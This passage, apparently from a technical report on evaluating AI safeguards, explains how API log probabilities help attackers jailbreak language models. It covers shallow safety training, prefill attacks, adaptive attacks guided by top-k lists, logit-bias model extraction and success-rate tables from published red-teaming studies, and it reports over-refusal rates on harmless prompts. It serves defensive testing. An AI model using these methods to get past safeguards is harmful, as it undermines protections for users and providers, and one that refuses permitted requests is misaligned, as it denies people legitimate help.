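Their explanation lies in the training data. People who write example responses don't write answers that begin by complying and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learnt to open with a refusal almost never generates a harmful opening, so the reward model rarely has anything to penalise later in the response. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation that doesn't depend on the training method. Once a refusal has started, the base model already gives the rest of it a high probability, so the error that drives learning is small at later positions, and training mostly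 changes the early ones.

Later experiments support the finding on newer models. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave models the openings of harmful answers, from a few dozen to thousands of tokens long, and checked the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases. With 25 supplied tokens, refusal rates on one public test set fell from nearly 100% to below 10% for several models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly, but was below 25% at 100 tokens. Qi and colleagues had tested two models of 7 billion parameters, and this result extends the pattern to a large commercial model. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, however, and its successors may behave differently.

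Safety training doesn't have to be shallow. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current models as shallow but presents one trained to assess each request before it answers. In that model, the divergence spreads across the assessment, peaks near the token that records the decision, and then fades. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models to work through safety questions, reports high divergence throughout the response on safety data. Both results come from the researchers' own models, so they don't establish how providers train theirs.

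When safety training mainly affects a model's first few output tokens, the log probabilities at those positions let an attacker compare the likelihood of a refusal with that of other openings. Those few tokens contain most of the available information, so the attacker doesn't need a full response.

Log probabilities show only what the model is likely to write next, which can differ from what its internal values encode. Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers. A simple classifier reading the model's internal values at that point separated harmful from harmless text with over 99.5% accuracy. Without the marker, the same models usually continued the harmful answer. A tester needs the weights to measure that internal signal, because a top-k list doesn't reflect it unless it affects the next token.

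### Tokens missing from the list

Since the list contains the k most likely tokens, every other token must be less likely than the last one listed. If the last of 20 listed tokens has a log probability of −7, no unlisted token can have a probability above exp(−7), or about 0.0009. When a token appears in some lists but not in others, Chauvin and colleagues use this bound and replace each missing value with the lowest log probability on that list.

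The bound is only an upper bound. An unlisted token might have a log probability of −7.1 or −30, and if a change to the prompt moved it from −15 to −9, the list would look the same. Adding up the listed probabilities gives a second limit. If the 20 listed tokens have a combined probability of 0.998, the rest of the vocabulary shares the remaining 0.002. This can be informative when the top of the list consists entirely of refusals, because it limits the combined probability of all unlisted openings.

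The lowest probability in a top-k list depends on the model's confidence as well as on k. When one token in a list of 20 has a probability of 0.9999, the other 19 share at most 0.0001, so the list includes very unlikely tokens. When the model has many reasonable ways to begin, the 20th token may still have a probability of 0.005. The token with a log probability of −10 in the earlier example would appear in the first list but probably not in the second. A list of five stops at a higher probability than a list of 20, so a tester who sees only five tokens can't judge from them what an attacker who sees 20 would learn.

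### A likely opening and a harmful answer

An attacker wants a complete harmful answer, and the list prices one token at a time. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of a harmful answer with a given opening is

P(opening) × P(harmful continuation, given the opening)

If a prompt gives the opening a probability of 0.3 and only one in ten such openings leads to a harmful answer, the probability of a harmful answer with that opening is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The other nine might turn into refusals, warnings or harmless generalities. If a second prompt gives the opening a probability of only 0.1, but six in ten of those openings lead to a harmful answer, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The second prompt is twice as good for the attacker, although the first looks three times as good when judged by the opening's probability alone.

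The second factor, the probability of the rest of a harmful answer given its opening, stays high after shallow training. Qi and colleagues give an extreme case, in which training reduces the probability of the answer's first token to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The whole answer then has a probability of 0, yet anything that produces the first token makes the rest certain. Real models are less extreme. Once five tokens of a harmful answer were in place, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued it 42.1% of the time, while a version that Qi and colleagues retrained to recover from bad openings did so 2.8% of the time. The same rise in the probability of the opening therefore helps an attacker about 15 times as much against the first model as against the second, and the list of log probabilities for the first position doesn't show which kind of model produced it.

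An attacker can't always read the second factor from later positions. The list at each position depends on the tokens the model has already chosen, so after the model draws "I cannot", every later list gives alternatives within a refusal. The attacker can see how an answer continues only in runs where the model starts one, or where the interface lets the attacker write the start.

Single tokens can also be ambiguous. "I cannot", "I apologize" and "I am unable" share a first token with "I can explain", so a high probability for "I" does not show whether the model will comply, and testers need to compare probabilities a token or two later. A harmful answer can also begin in dozens of ways, so the probability of any one opening understates the total probability of a harmful answer. A tester who reports log probabilities should say which tokens they counted as the start of an answer, and should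 still pass complete responses to a judge.

### Values that change between identical queries

The same query can return a different log probability a minute later. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" repeatedly over two weeks in August 2025, and the log probability of each token fluctuated around its average. They attribute such variation partly to processors handling many requests together and partly to differences between the machines that serve successive requests. The first cause probably also made the text vary in Larsen's tests.

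In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between identical runs. They tested open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of processor, with 50 runs for each setting. For about 90% of the top-ten tokens, the highest and lowest probabilities differed by less than 0.01%, and for about 1% the gap reached 5%. Tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied most. The researchers ran each model on a single processor, which they consider the best case for repeatable results, so probabilities from a commercial service spread over many machines may vary more.

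Fu and colleagues also found that the logits varied by similar amounts at every level of probability, so very small probabilities are not the most reliable ones to read. The softmax shrinks this variation near 0 and 1, and taking the logarithm restores it for unlikely tokens. For example, suppose a disturbance raises one token's logit by 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged. If the token's probability was 0.5, it moves to 0.525, and its log probability rises by about 0.05. If its log probability was −10, its probability moves from 0.000045 to 0.000050, which is invisible on a scale from 0 to 1, but its log probability rises by the full 0.1.

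Noise of that size doesn't obscure a difference between −10 and −8, but it could easily obscure one between −10 and −9.95. Small apparent improvements may therefore be noise, and the attacker needs repeated queries to tell them apart from real ones. This removes some of the advantage of reading a log probability once, although averaging ten log probabilities still takes far fewer queries than drawing 66,000 samples.

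Response text also varies when the same prompt is repeated, and by different amounts in models from the same company. *The Great Pretender* (2026) reports an experiment in which two Claude models received each prompt ten times at temperature 0. The responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A tester comparing a safeguard's results before and after a change has to allow for this variation, with or without log probabilities.

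### Reasoning before the answer

Everything so far assumes that the first visible token follows directly from the prompt. With a reasoning model, it also depends on the hidden text in between. If r stands for the hidden reasoning, the probability of an opening is an average over all the reasoning the model might have generated:

P(opening, given the prompt) = Σᵣ P(r, given the prompt) × P(opening, given the prompt and r)

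A log probability for the first visible token would reflect only the reasoning r that the model sampled in that query. Suppose the model reasons its way to a refusal 90% of the time and decides to comply the other 10%. Suppose also that the opening of an answer has a probability of 0.001 after it decides to refuse and 0.999 after it decides to comply. The overall probability of that opening is about 10%. In nine queries out of ten, however, the attacker would see a log probability of −6.9 and conclude that an answer was about a hundred times less likely than it is. In the tenth, they would see the answer itself, which text-only access would also show.

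When a reasoning model exposes log probabilities only for its final answer, they are much less useful, and sampling responses is a better way to measure a prompt's effect. This matters less for OpenAI's models, because the API mostly rejects requests for log probabilities when reasoning is on. With an open-weight reasoning model, the attacker can also read the log probabilities of the reasoning, and so can trace step by step how the prompt leads to the decision to comply or refuse.

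### What many outputs reveal about the model itself

Log probabilities also reveal something about the model that doesn't depend on the request. To compute the logits, a language model multiplies a list of numbers called the hidden vector, h, by a fixed table of weights called the final layer, W, so the logits are z = Wh. The vocabulary may hold 100,000 tokens, each with its own logit, but h typically has only a few thousand numbers, so the logits can't vary independently.

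For example, let h be a single number and let the vocabulary have three tokens, with W equal to (2, 1, −1). When h is 1 the logits are 2, 1 and −1, and when h is 3 they are 6, 3 and −3. The gap between the first and third tokens is always three times the gap between the first and second. Since differences in log probability equal differences in logits, someone who collected several outputs would notice the fixed ratio and infer that a single number determined them all. The same reasoning applies to a real model, where h contains thousands of numbers. A collector gathers complete outputs until new ones are combinations of the old ones, and the number of outputs needed to reach that point is the width of the hidden vector.

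Two teams used this to measure the widths of commercial models in early 2024. Both used logit bias to read the log probabilities of unlisted tokens, which OpenAI's interface still allowed, and rebuilt complete outputs over many queries. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) measured five OpenAI models with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct. They also recovered the final layer of the two oldest models almost exactly, up to a mathematical transformation that the outputs can't reveal. For the other three, they only estimated the cost of recovering it.

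| OpenAI model | Width of hidden vector | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently reached similar conclusions. They collected nearly 6,000 complete outputs from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000 and estimated a width of at most about 4,600 to 4,650. They judged the true width to be 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and errors in the data can only inflate the estimate. OpenAI's interface returned different values for identical queries, so they had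 to design their method around the variation. Carlini and colleagues don't seem to have had this problem, perhaps because they had a more stable connection to the models.

Neither result is a jailbreak. Knowing that a model is 4,096 numbers wide doesn't make it any more likely to answer a harmful request, and neither team tried to obtain a harmful response. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the final layer, though they suggest it might help other attacks in future. For Finlayson and colleagues, the most dangerous consequence might be that copying a model's behaviour from its complete outputs becomes about 25 times cheaper for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo. These are risks to a company's trade secrets, and a tester judging a safety measure should record them separately from jailbreaks, because a safeguard that stops every jailbreak can still leave the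 model's width exposed.

Some information in the outputs could still help someone plan a jailbreak. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a change in outputs without a change in the underlying structure suggests that the provider has edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 model endpoints for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, though no provider confirmed one. An attacker could use the same monitoring to detect when a provider has altered a model, perhaps to block a known jailbreak. Both teams cite earlier work by Morris and others that reconstructed hidden prompts from log probabilities.

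Even without log probabilities, a customer who can set logit bias can infer relative logits from how the chosen token changes as the bias changes. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the most efficient method needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when the API returned top-5 log probabilities. An attacker can therefore recover the same logits from text and logit bias alone with about 15 times as many requests. OpenAI's March 2024 change made extraction much harder but kept both features, so attackers could still see the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. When a refusal starts to weaken, those tokens are likely to include the openings of competing responses.

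## What published tests found with and without log probabilities

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) used log probabilities in a working attack, described in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. They tested models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others with 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. The attacks were adaptive because the team tailored its prompts to each model, although not to each request. When a model returned log probabilities, the team also used them to check whether a change to the prompt had helped.

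These models are old now, and the newest from OpenAI is a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The results are still useful because the team reported them for many of its prompts both with and without the feedback.

| Model | Prompt alone | Prompt and feedback | Prompt, feedback and reuse of earlier successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | Not needed | Not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | Not reported | 96% |
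| GPT-4o, standard prompt | 0% | Little or no gain | Not reported |
| GPT-4o, prompt written for it | 72% | Not reported | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 70% | 100% | Not reported |
| R2D2-7B, standard prompt | 8% | Not reported | 12% |
| R2D2-7B, prompt written for it | 90% | 100% | Not reported |

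R2D2's developers had trained it specifically to resist an earlier kind of jailbreak. The two larger Llama-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, also went from 0% to 100%. The Llama-2 row shows 50%, but the paper's text gives 48%, a difference of one request out of 50.

### How much the feedback added

The clearest result is for Llama-3-Instruct-8B, where the same prompt succeeded on none of the 50 requests without log probabilities and on all 50 with them. On Gemma-7B, log probabilities raised the success rate from 20% to 84%. They gave the team enough information to get past most or all of the refusals on both models, even though those refusals looked solid from the text alone.

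On Llama-2-Chat-7B, attacks guided only by log probabilities succeeded on about half of the requests. The rest succeeded when the team started from what had worked on an easier request. This method still depended on log probabilities, both for the earlier success and for the attack on the harder request. A tester who attacked each request from scratch would have reported a success rate of about 50% and might have concluded that the model was safe against the other half of the requests.

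For GPT-4 Turbo, the paper gives only the combined effect of feedback and reuse, a rise from 28% to 96%. For GPT-4o, the 72% is not a true text-only baseline, because Andriushchenko and colleagues had refined that prompt by watching log probabilities on one example request. The rise from 72% to 100% therefore understates what log probabilities contributed, while the rise from 0% to 100% overstates it because a person also rewrote the prompt in between.

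Log probability feedback helped little when the starting prompt suited the model badly. It barely improved the standard prompt's results on GPT-4o. On R2D2, it raised success only from 8% to 12%, even with reuse. A different prompt reached 90% on R2D2 without feedback, so the choice of prompt mattered far more for that model than access to log probabilities.

A result on Gemma-7B suggests one reason log-probability feedback can fail. Among several versions of the attack, the one with the lowest success rate didn't have the lowest log probability for a compliant opening. The model often began as the attacker wanted and then answered an unrelated request.

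Another weakness of comparing a prompt alone with a prompt plus feedback is that the attacker with feedback sends many more queries. The team allowed up to 10,000 queries in a run and up to ten runs per request. A prompt that works once in 100 attempts would appear in the table as 0% about 60% of the time, but an attacker who sent it 500 times for each request would almost always succeed. A fair control would give a text-only attacker the same number of queries, and the figures above include no such attacker.

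Blind repetition probably doesn't explain most of the gain. One run was usually enough, and on the open models most requests took fewer than 200 queries once the team could start from an earlier success. With so few queries, blind repetition works only if the prompt already succeeds at least about once in 100 attempts. It would be surprising if nearly all the refusals that feedback overcame were already that weak.

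OpenAI's interface also made attacks harder, because it returned log probabilities for only the top 20 tokens and the values changed between identical queries. When Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed, the first token's log probability varied. They found the short list a minor obstacle and the noise a larger one, which made the feedback less effective, but they still reached a 96% attack success rate.

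### What text-only attacks achieved on the same models

The paper collects results from other teams that had already attacked some of these models with text alone. On Llama-2-Chat-7B, two automated attacks had success rates of 4% and 10%. A third, which reworded requests persuasively, reached 92% with ten attempts per request and 46% with one. Not having log probabilities would therefore have lowered an attacker's success rate only slightly with the best of these methods, but greatly with the other two.

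The gap is smaller for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Text-only attacks had reached 60%, 80% and 94% before the team's prompt reached 100%, also without feedback, so log probabilities could not raise the success rate any further.

The team reached a 96% success rate on GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 59% for the best earlier result. The gain from 28% to 96% within the team's own tests is better evidence, even though it includes reuse, because the 59% was measured on a different set of harmful requests with a different judge.

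These figures suggest that log probabilities made attacks more reliable. Text-only success rates on one model ranged from 4% to 92% depending on the attack, so a text-only attacker needed a well-designed one. On nearly every model that returned log probabilities, a fairly simple attack that used them reached a success rate of 96% or more, provided that the starting prompt was reasonable.

### Models that withheld log probabilities

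Anthropic's Claude models returned no log probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues couldn't use them as feedback. They tried two other approaches. They sent Claude material they had developed with GPT-4's log probabilities, and they used a feature of Anthropic's interface that let customers write the first words of the model's reply.

| Model | Prompt alone, one attempt | With material from GPT-4, one attempt | With material from GPT-4, up to 100 attempts | Attacker writes the start of the reply, up to 100 attempts |
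|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 70% | 40% | 54% | 100% |
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 68% | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 96% | 96% | 100% |

The material from GPT-4 raised the success rate of a single attempt from 0% to 68% on Claude 3 Haiku, from 2% to 70% on Claude 3 Sonnet, and from 48% to 96% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's decision to withhold log probabilities gave these models limited protection, because the attackers could get log probabilities from OpenAI. A tester who assumes text-only access to the target should therefore consider whether the attacker could prepare on another model that returns more than text, which is always possible with open-weight models.

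The prompt alone worked so well on Claude 2.0 that the material borrowed from another company's model added nothing, and on Claude Instant 1.2 that material seems to have made the attack less effective. The attack never succeeded on Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus in up to 100 attempts at each request. Those two models might also have resisted an attack guided by their own log probabilities, but nobody outside Anthropic could check. The study shows only that an attack developed on one company's model can fail entirely on another's.

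Controlling the start of the reply produced a higher success rate than the borrowed material on every model where that material fell short of 100%. It reached 100% on all seven models, although Claude 2.1 required many attempts and GPT-4 wrongly judged some of Claude 2.1's responses harmful. Withholding log probabilities did not protect any of these models from an attacker with this control. This fits the evidence that safety training mostly affects the opening tokens.

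### Newer attacks that use log probabilities or replace them

Models have changed a lot since those tests, and fewer of the strongest ones return log probabilities. *JULI* (Wang, Hu and Wagner, 2025), on the ICLR 2026 programme, reports an average harmfulness score of 4.19 out of 5 on Gemini 2.5 Pro for an attacker who sees the top-5 log probabilities and can have the model continue a partial reply. *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that some text-only interfaces are also exploitable if they let the attacker sample repeatedly and have the model continue a partial reply.

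Neither paper's average scores can be converted into success rates, because an average of 4 could come from many moderately harmful answers or from a mix of complete answers and refusals. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, an attacker who could write the start of the reply but had no log probabilities scored only 1.91, and the best attack that used the prompt alone scored 2.52. Writing the start of the reply, which had been enough on the Claude models of 2024, was therefore not enough on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an attack that also read log probabilities did much better.

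Log probabilities gave a large advantage on one Google model, but the results on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash were less clear. The prompt-only attack scored 3.13 and the log-probability attack 2.52, although the log-probability attack scored higher on a measure that gives more weight to how informative the answer is.

### Current models and text-only attackers

The largest recent test of text-only attacks is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026). Franco tested three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and explicitly excluded log probabilities from the threat model. Another language model wrote the attack prompts. Five models from different companies judged the apparent successes, and Franco counted a jailbreak only when at least four agreed.

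| Design of the attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, developing several prompts at once and dropping weak ones | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Adaptive, revising a prompt after each response | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial run) | Not run |
| One persuasive rewording, without feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static disguises, such as encoding the request | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

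Text feedback clearly helps an attacker. The adaptive attacks, which read the model's responses, succeeded on up to 8.75% of requests, while the static disguises almost never worked in nearly 47,000 attempts on each of two models. A test that used only static prompts would have measured a 0.17% success rate against Opus 4.8, about a fiftieth of the strongest attack's rate.

Fable 5.1 was the exception, because a single rewording with no feedback worked almost as well on it as the best adaptive attack. Across the two designs that Franco ran on all three models, Fable 5.1, the newest, was also the least robust, at 8.19% compared with 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 2.72% for Fable 5. Some of that gap may come from the attacker, because Franco used a newer model to write the prompts for Fable 5.1 than for the other two.

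Fable 5's advantage under the strongest attack also needs careful interpretation, because the model declined to reply at all much more often than Opus 4.8. Among the prompts each model answered, the attack success rates were close, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8.

Franco concludes that even the best models are "reliably breakable" under sustained automated pressure. That is a little strong for an individual attacker, who would fail more than nine times in ten to get a particular harmful answer with these attacks. It better describes the provider's position, since a small success rate over millions of conversations produces a steady supply of harmful responses. The attackers also used no more than about 100 prompts per request. Most successes came within the first one or two revisions, which Franco takes as a sign that more revisions would add little. That may be right for these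 attacks, but it doesn't show what a different attack could do with thousands of queries.

In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, described an automated attack on the classifiers that protect Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The attacker had a much larger budget but less information, learning only whether each input had triggered a block. Against Anthropic's classifiers, the attack raised the average score on a set of biological misuse questions from 0% to 25.5%, using about 660,000 queries that cost roughly $330. Against the classifier that screens inputs to GPT-5, the average reached 75.6% after about 800,000 queries. The scores measure how much of the required technical detail the answers contained, so they aren't success rates either.

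Hiding the classifier's score didn't stop a patient attacker, but it made the attack very long. UK AISI's accounts were exempt from bans, and it expects that an ordinary customer who triggered so many blocks would lose their account. The attack took months to develop. It targeted only the classifiers, so the testers used a separate, simpler jailbreak to get past the model's own refusals.

Other AISI results show how long skilled testers need, but not how much their access helped. In a talk summarised as *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that the institute had jailbroken every system it had tested, and that the time needed on some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI later took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the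 test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from confirming that the final version was effective. Government testers may have access that customers lack, so these times can't be used to estimate the effort a text-only attacker would need.

### Why the rates can't be subtracted

The difference between the 96% for GPT-4 Turbo with log probabilities and the 8.52% for Opus 4.8 without them doesn't measure how much log probabilities help an attacker, because the two tests differ in nearly everything else. The models are about two and a half years apart, the tests used different harmful requests and judges, and the attacker on GPT-4 Turbo could send about a thousand times as many queries. Either Anthropic's safety training or the lower query limit could account for most of the gap.

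The choice of judge and the number of attempts can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open models and scored the responses in several ways. Attacks that translated the request into a less common language succeeded 96.0% of the time when a keyword rule was the judge and 2.7% when a language model was. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two other attacks. In a further experiment, they sampled 100 responses to each unchanged harmful request, without using log probabilities, and the language-model judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests.

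Comparisons within one study avoid some of these problems. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tests three attacks on the same seven open models, one using text alone, one using log probabilities and one using the weights. The log-probability attack, labeled "gray-box" in the paper, is the one from 2024. But the attack changes along with the access, so a higher success rate at one level could come from a better attack rather than better information.

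The *JULI* paper includes a narrower test that varies only the attacker's access to log probabilities. The same attack on the open model Llama-3-8B scored 3.05 for informative harmful answers when the attacker saw log probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and 2.21 when the attacker saw only the top five. Wang, Hu and Wagner call the two results comparable, although a drop of more than a quarter seems notable. The attack still worked with the shorter list, but the test doesn't include an attacker who sees no log probabilities.

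None of these studies compares the same attacker, with the same prompts and budget, on a current frontier model with and without a top-k list. The best evidence of what the list adds comes from the open models of 2024, where the gain ranged from 0 to 100 percentage points. Testers therefore have no sound way to adjust a text-only success rate to account for log probabilities. Testing a safeguard on a model that returns them, such as GPT-6 Sol with reasoning off, requires an attack that uses them.

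## Designing a test of a safety measure

Success rates from published studies don't carry over to a different model or attacker, so a tester has to measure the safeguard directly. The tester first writes down what the safeguard is claimed to prevent, then chooses requests, measures how the model responds to them without an attack, decides what access and attacks to use, fixes a budget, and records the conditions. Most of these choices should come before the first query, because a tester who has seen results can unintentionally pick conditions that make the safeguard look good.

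### Write the claim

No test can refute the claim that a model is "robust to jailbreaks", because the claim doesn't specify an attacker or a limit. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK's AI Security Institute recommends that developers start by turning their policies into requirements. For example, a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The institute also says it is useful for developers to state which threat actors they have in mind and what they assume about those actors.

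Where log probabilities may be available, the interface is one of those assumptions. A claim that a tester could check might read:

> With reasoning off and the new output filter on, an attacker who sees the text and the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and who can send up to 500 queries per request, gets a harmful answer to fewer than 2% of the requests in the test set.

A success rate of 5% under these conditions would refute the claim. If an attacker with 50,000 queries does better, the claim still holds, but readers can see that it doesn't cover that attacker. Someone has to set the 2% threshold by judging how much harm is tolerable, because the test can't determine that.

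The claim should also say whether it covers one component or the whole system. The institute distinguishes between safeguards that stop users from eliciting harmful behaviour and those that stop attackers from using the system at all, such as account bans. Testing everything together shows what a real attacker would face, but a strong filter can hide that the model behind it has stopped refusing. Each component therefore needs to be tested alone to show whether it works.

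### Choose harmful requests and matching harmless ones

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so testers also need to check whether it answers harmless requests. These requests need to be similar enough to the harmful ones that the safeguard has to tell them apart.

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) is a public test set built on this plan. Red teamers, who attack systems to test them, wrote 500 disguised harmful prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, and a harmless counterpart for each. One harmful prompt asks for a modern retelling of a 1950 robbery in Boston, including how the robbers disable today's security systems. Its counterpart asks for an account of the robbery. Each harmful prompt also has four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a dangerous response would contain, which a panel of three language models answers by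 majority vote. A tested model's risk score is the average percentage of questions answered "yes".

| Model | Risk score (0 to 100) | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8% |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk of the 26 models tested, but it refused more than one in five harmless prompts. OpenAI's o1 was somewhat riskier but refused about a quarter as many, so choosing between them requires both scores. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may balance the two scores differently.

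The robbery example also shows a weakness in the pairing, because only the harmful prompt asks for an imagined scene. A filter that blocked every such request would stop the harmful prompt and allow the harmless one, and so would seem better at recognizing harm than it is. Testers should add harmless requests that use the same disguises as the harmful ones, such as innocent questions in code or requests for innocent fiction.

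Testing a safeguard requires enough harmless prompts to estimate how often it blocks them. Niloy and Rahaman added a reminder to refuse harmful requests to the system prompt. By their rule-based judge, this cut attack success by 40 percentage points on both models, to 10% for Mistral-7B and 5% for Llama 3.1 8B. They didn't measure how often the reminder made the models refuse harmless requests, so part of the gain could come from refusing more of everything. They tested their other three safeguards on ten harmless prompts. A filter that blocks one harmless prompt in five would still have an 11% chance of blocking none of those ten.

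### Measure the rate with no attack

The tester next sends the plain harmful requests, several times each, using the same settings and judge as in the later attacks. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, scores systems on their resilience gap, which is the share of acceptable responses without an attack minus the share under attack.

The gap between a model's rates of acceptable responses with and without an attack is useful only alongside the rates themselves. If one model responds acceptably 99% of the time without an attack and 80% under attack, its gap is 19 points. A second model that goes from 60% to 58% has a gap of 2 points, but under attack it gives harmful responses about twice as often as the first.

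A safeguard also needs its own baseline, the same attack on the same model with the safeguard off. Niloy and Rahaman had each model paraphrase incoming prompts before answering them, to strip out disguises. Attack success fell from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B, or from 10 to 12 of 20 prompts. Two extra successes are too few to show that paraphrasing did harm, but a developer who had tested it only on Llama would have had no reason to doubt that it would work on Mistral.

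### Decide what access testers get

A test has to cover at least the attacker described in the safety claim. If customers can request log probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, the test has to include an attack that uses them. Testers should also try attacks that require more access than the public has, and report the results for each level of access separately.

| Tester's access | Attacker it represents | What it means if the safeguard fails at this level but not at the one above |
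|---|---|---|
| Text only | A chatbot user | Anyone who can type a prompt may get past it |
| Everything the public API returns | A customer with an account | It may hold back chatbot users but not customers |
| Log probabilities that the API withholds | A customer after a change or fault in the interface | It relies on the provider continuing to withhold them |
| Weights and internal values | Someone who has copied the model, or any user of an open-weight one | It relies on the weights staying secret |

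European guidance supports giving evaluators more access than the public gets. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code, published in July 2025, as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute) covers the most advanced models. In an appendix, providers that sign it agree to give evaluation teams adequate access, including, "as appropriate", logits, activations, gradients and the model's reasoning, and to let them use the versions with the fewest safety measures. The same appendix commits providers to testing their safety measures under pressure such as jailbreaking, so this access applies to tests of safeguards as well as capabilities.

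A provider could use the words "as appropriate" to argue that a particular test doesn't need logits. The chapter also tells providers to consider the security risks of wider access. But it requires evaluators to be at least as good as the relevant attackers at getting results out of a model. It gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations, which may be too short for an adaptive attack on a strong safeguard, since the UK institute's attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers took months to develop.

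The AI Security Institute recommends that outside testers gather evidence or assess the developer's evidence, but its summary of the principles doesn't specify what those testers should be able to see.

### Should testers see log probabilities that the public can't?

The best reason to give testers log probabilities is that they can reveal failures too rare to find by sampling. Suppose a developer retrains a model, and a tester draws 100 responses to each harmful request before and after. All of the responses are refusals. For one request, the log probability of the most likely compliant opening might have fallen from −9 to −14, a drop in probability from about 120 in a million to less than one in a million. It might also have stayed at −9, in which case the retraining did nothing for that request. Without log probabilities, the tester would need far more samples to distinguish these cases,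 although the opening is only the first part of a harmful answer.

A second reason is that interfaces change, as OpenAI's has several times. A safeguard that passes the test only when log probabilities are hidden could fail if a later update, made by people unaware of the test, exposes them.

Giving testers more access than real attackers have can lead to rejecting a measure because of an attack that nobody can mount. Suppose a text-only attacker gets past a filter on 1% of requests, while a tester who sees hidden log probabilities gets past it on 60%. If the provider doesn't return log probabilities and has no plans to, the 1% describes the risk to the public much better. Rejecting the filter could leave users with something worse, or push the developer towards a stricter model that refuses more harmless requests. Too much extra access also makes a test useless for choosing between safeguards,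 since most would fail against someone who can edit the weights.

Supporters of wider access sometimes appeal to an old security principle that a system should remain safe when the attacker knows how it works. This principle supports telling testers how a safeguard is built, but it is weaker support for showing them every value the system computes, because a system with a public design can still keep some values secret.

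The disagreement over testing with log probabilities that the interface hides is easier to resolve if the tester keeps the results with and without them separate. A safety claim holds or fails based on the attack success rate at the level of access the claim names. If an attack succeeds only when the tester can see the hidden log probabilities, the report states that the result holds as long as the interface withholds them, and the developer has to repeat the test before exposing them. This disagreement doesn't arise for open-weight models, because every attacker can read the log probabilities.

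### Use adaptive attacks as well as static ones

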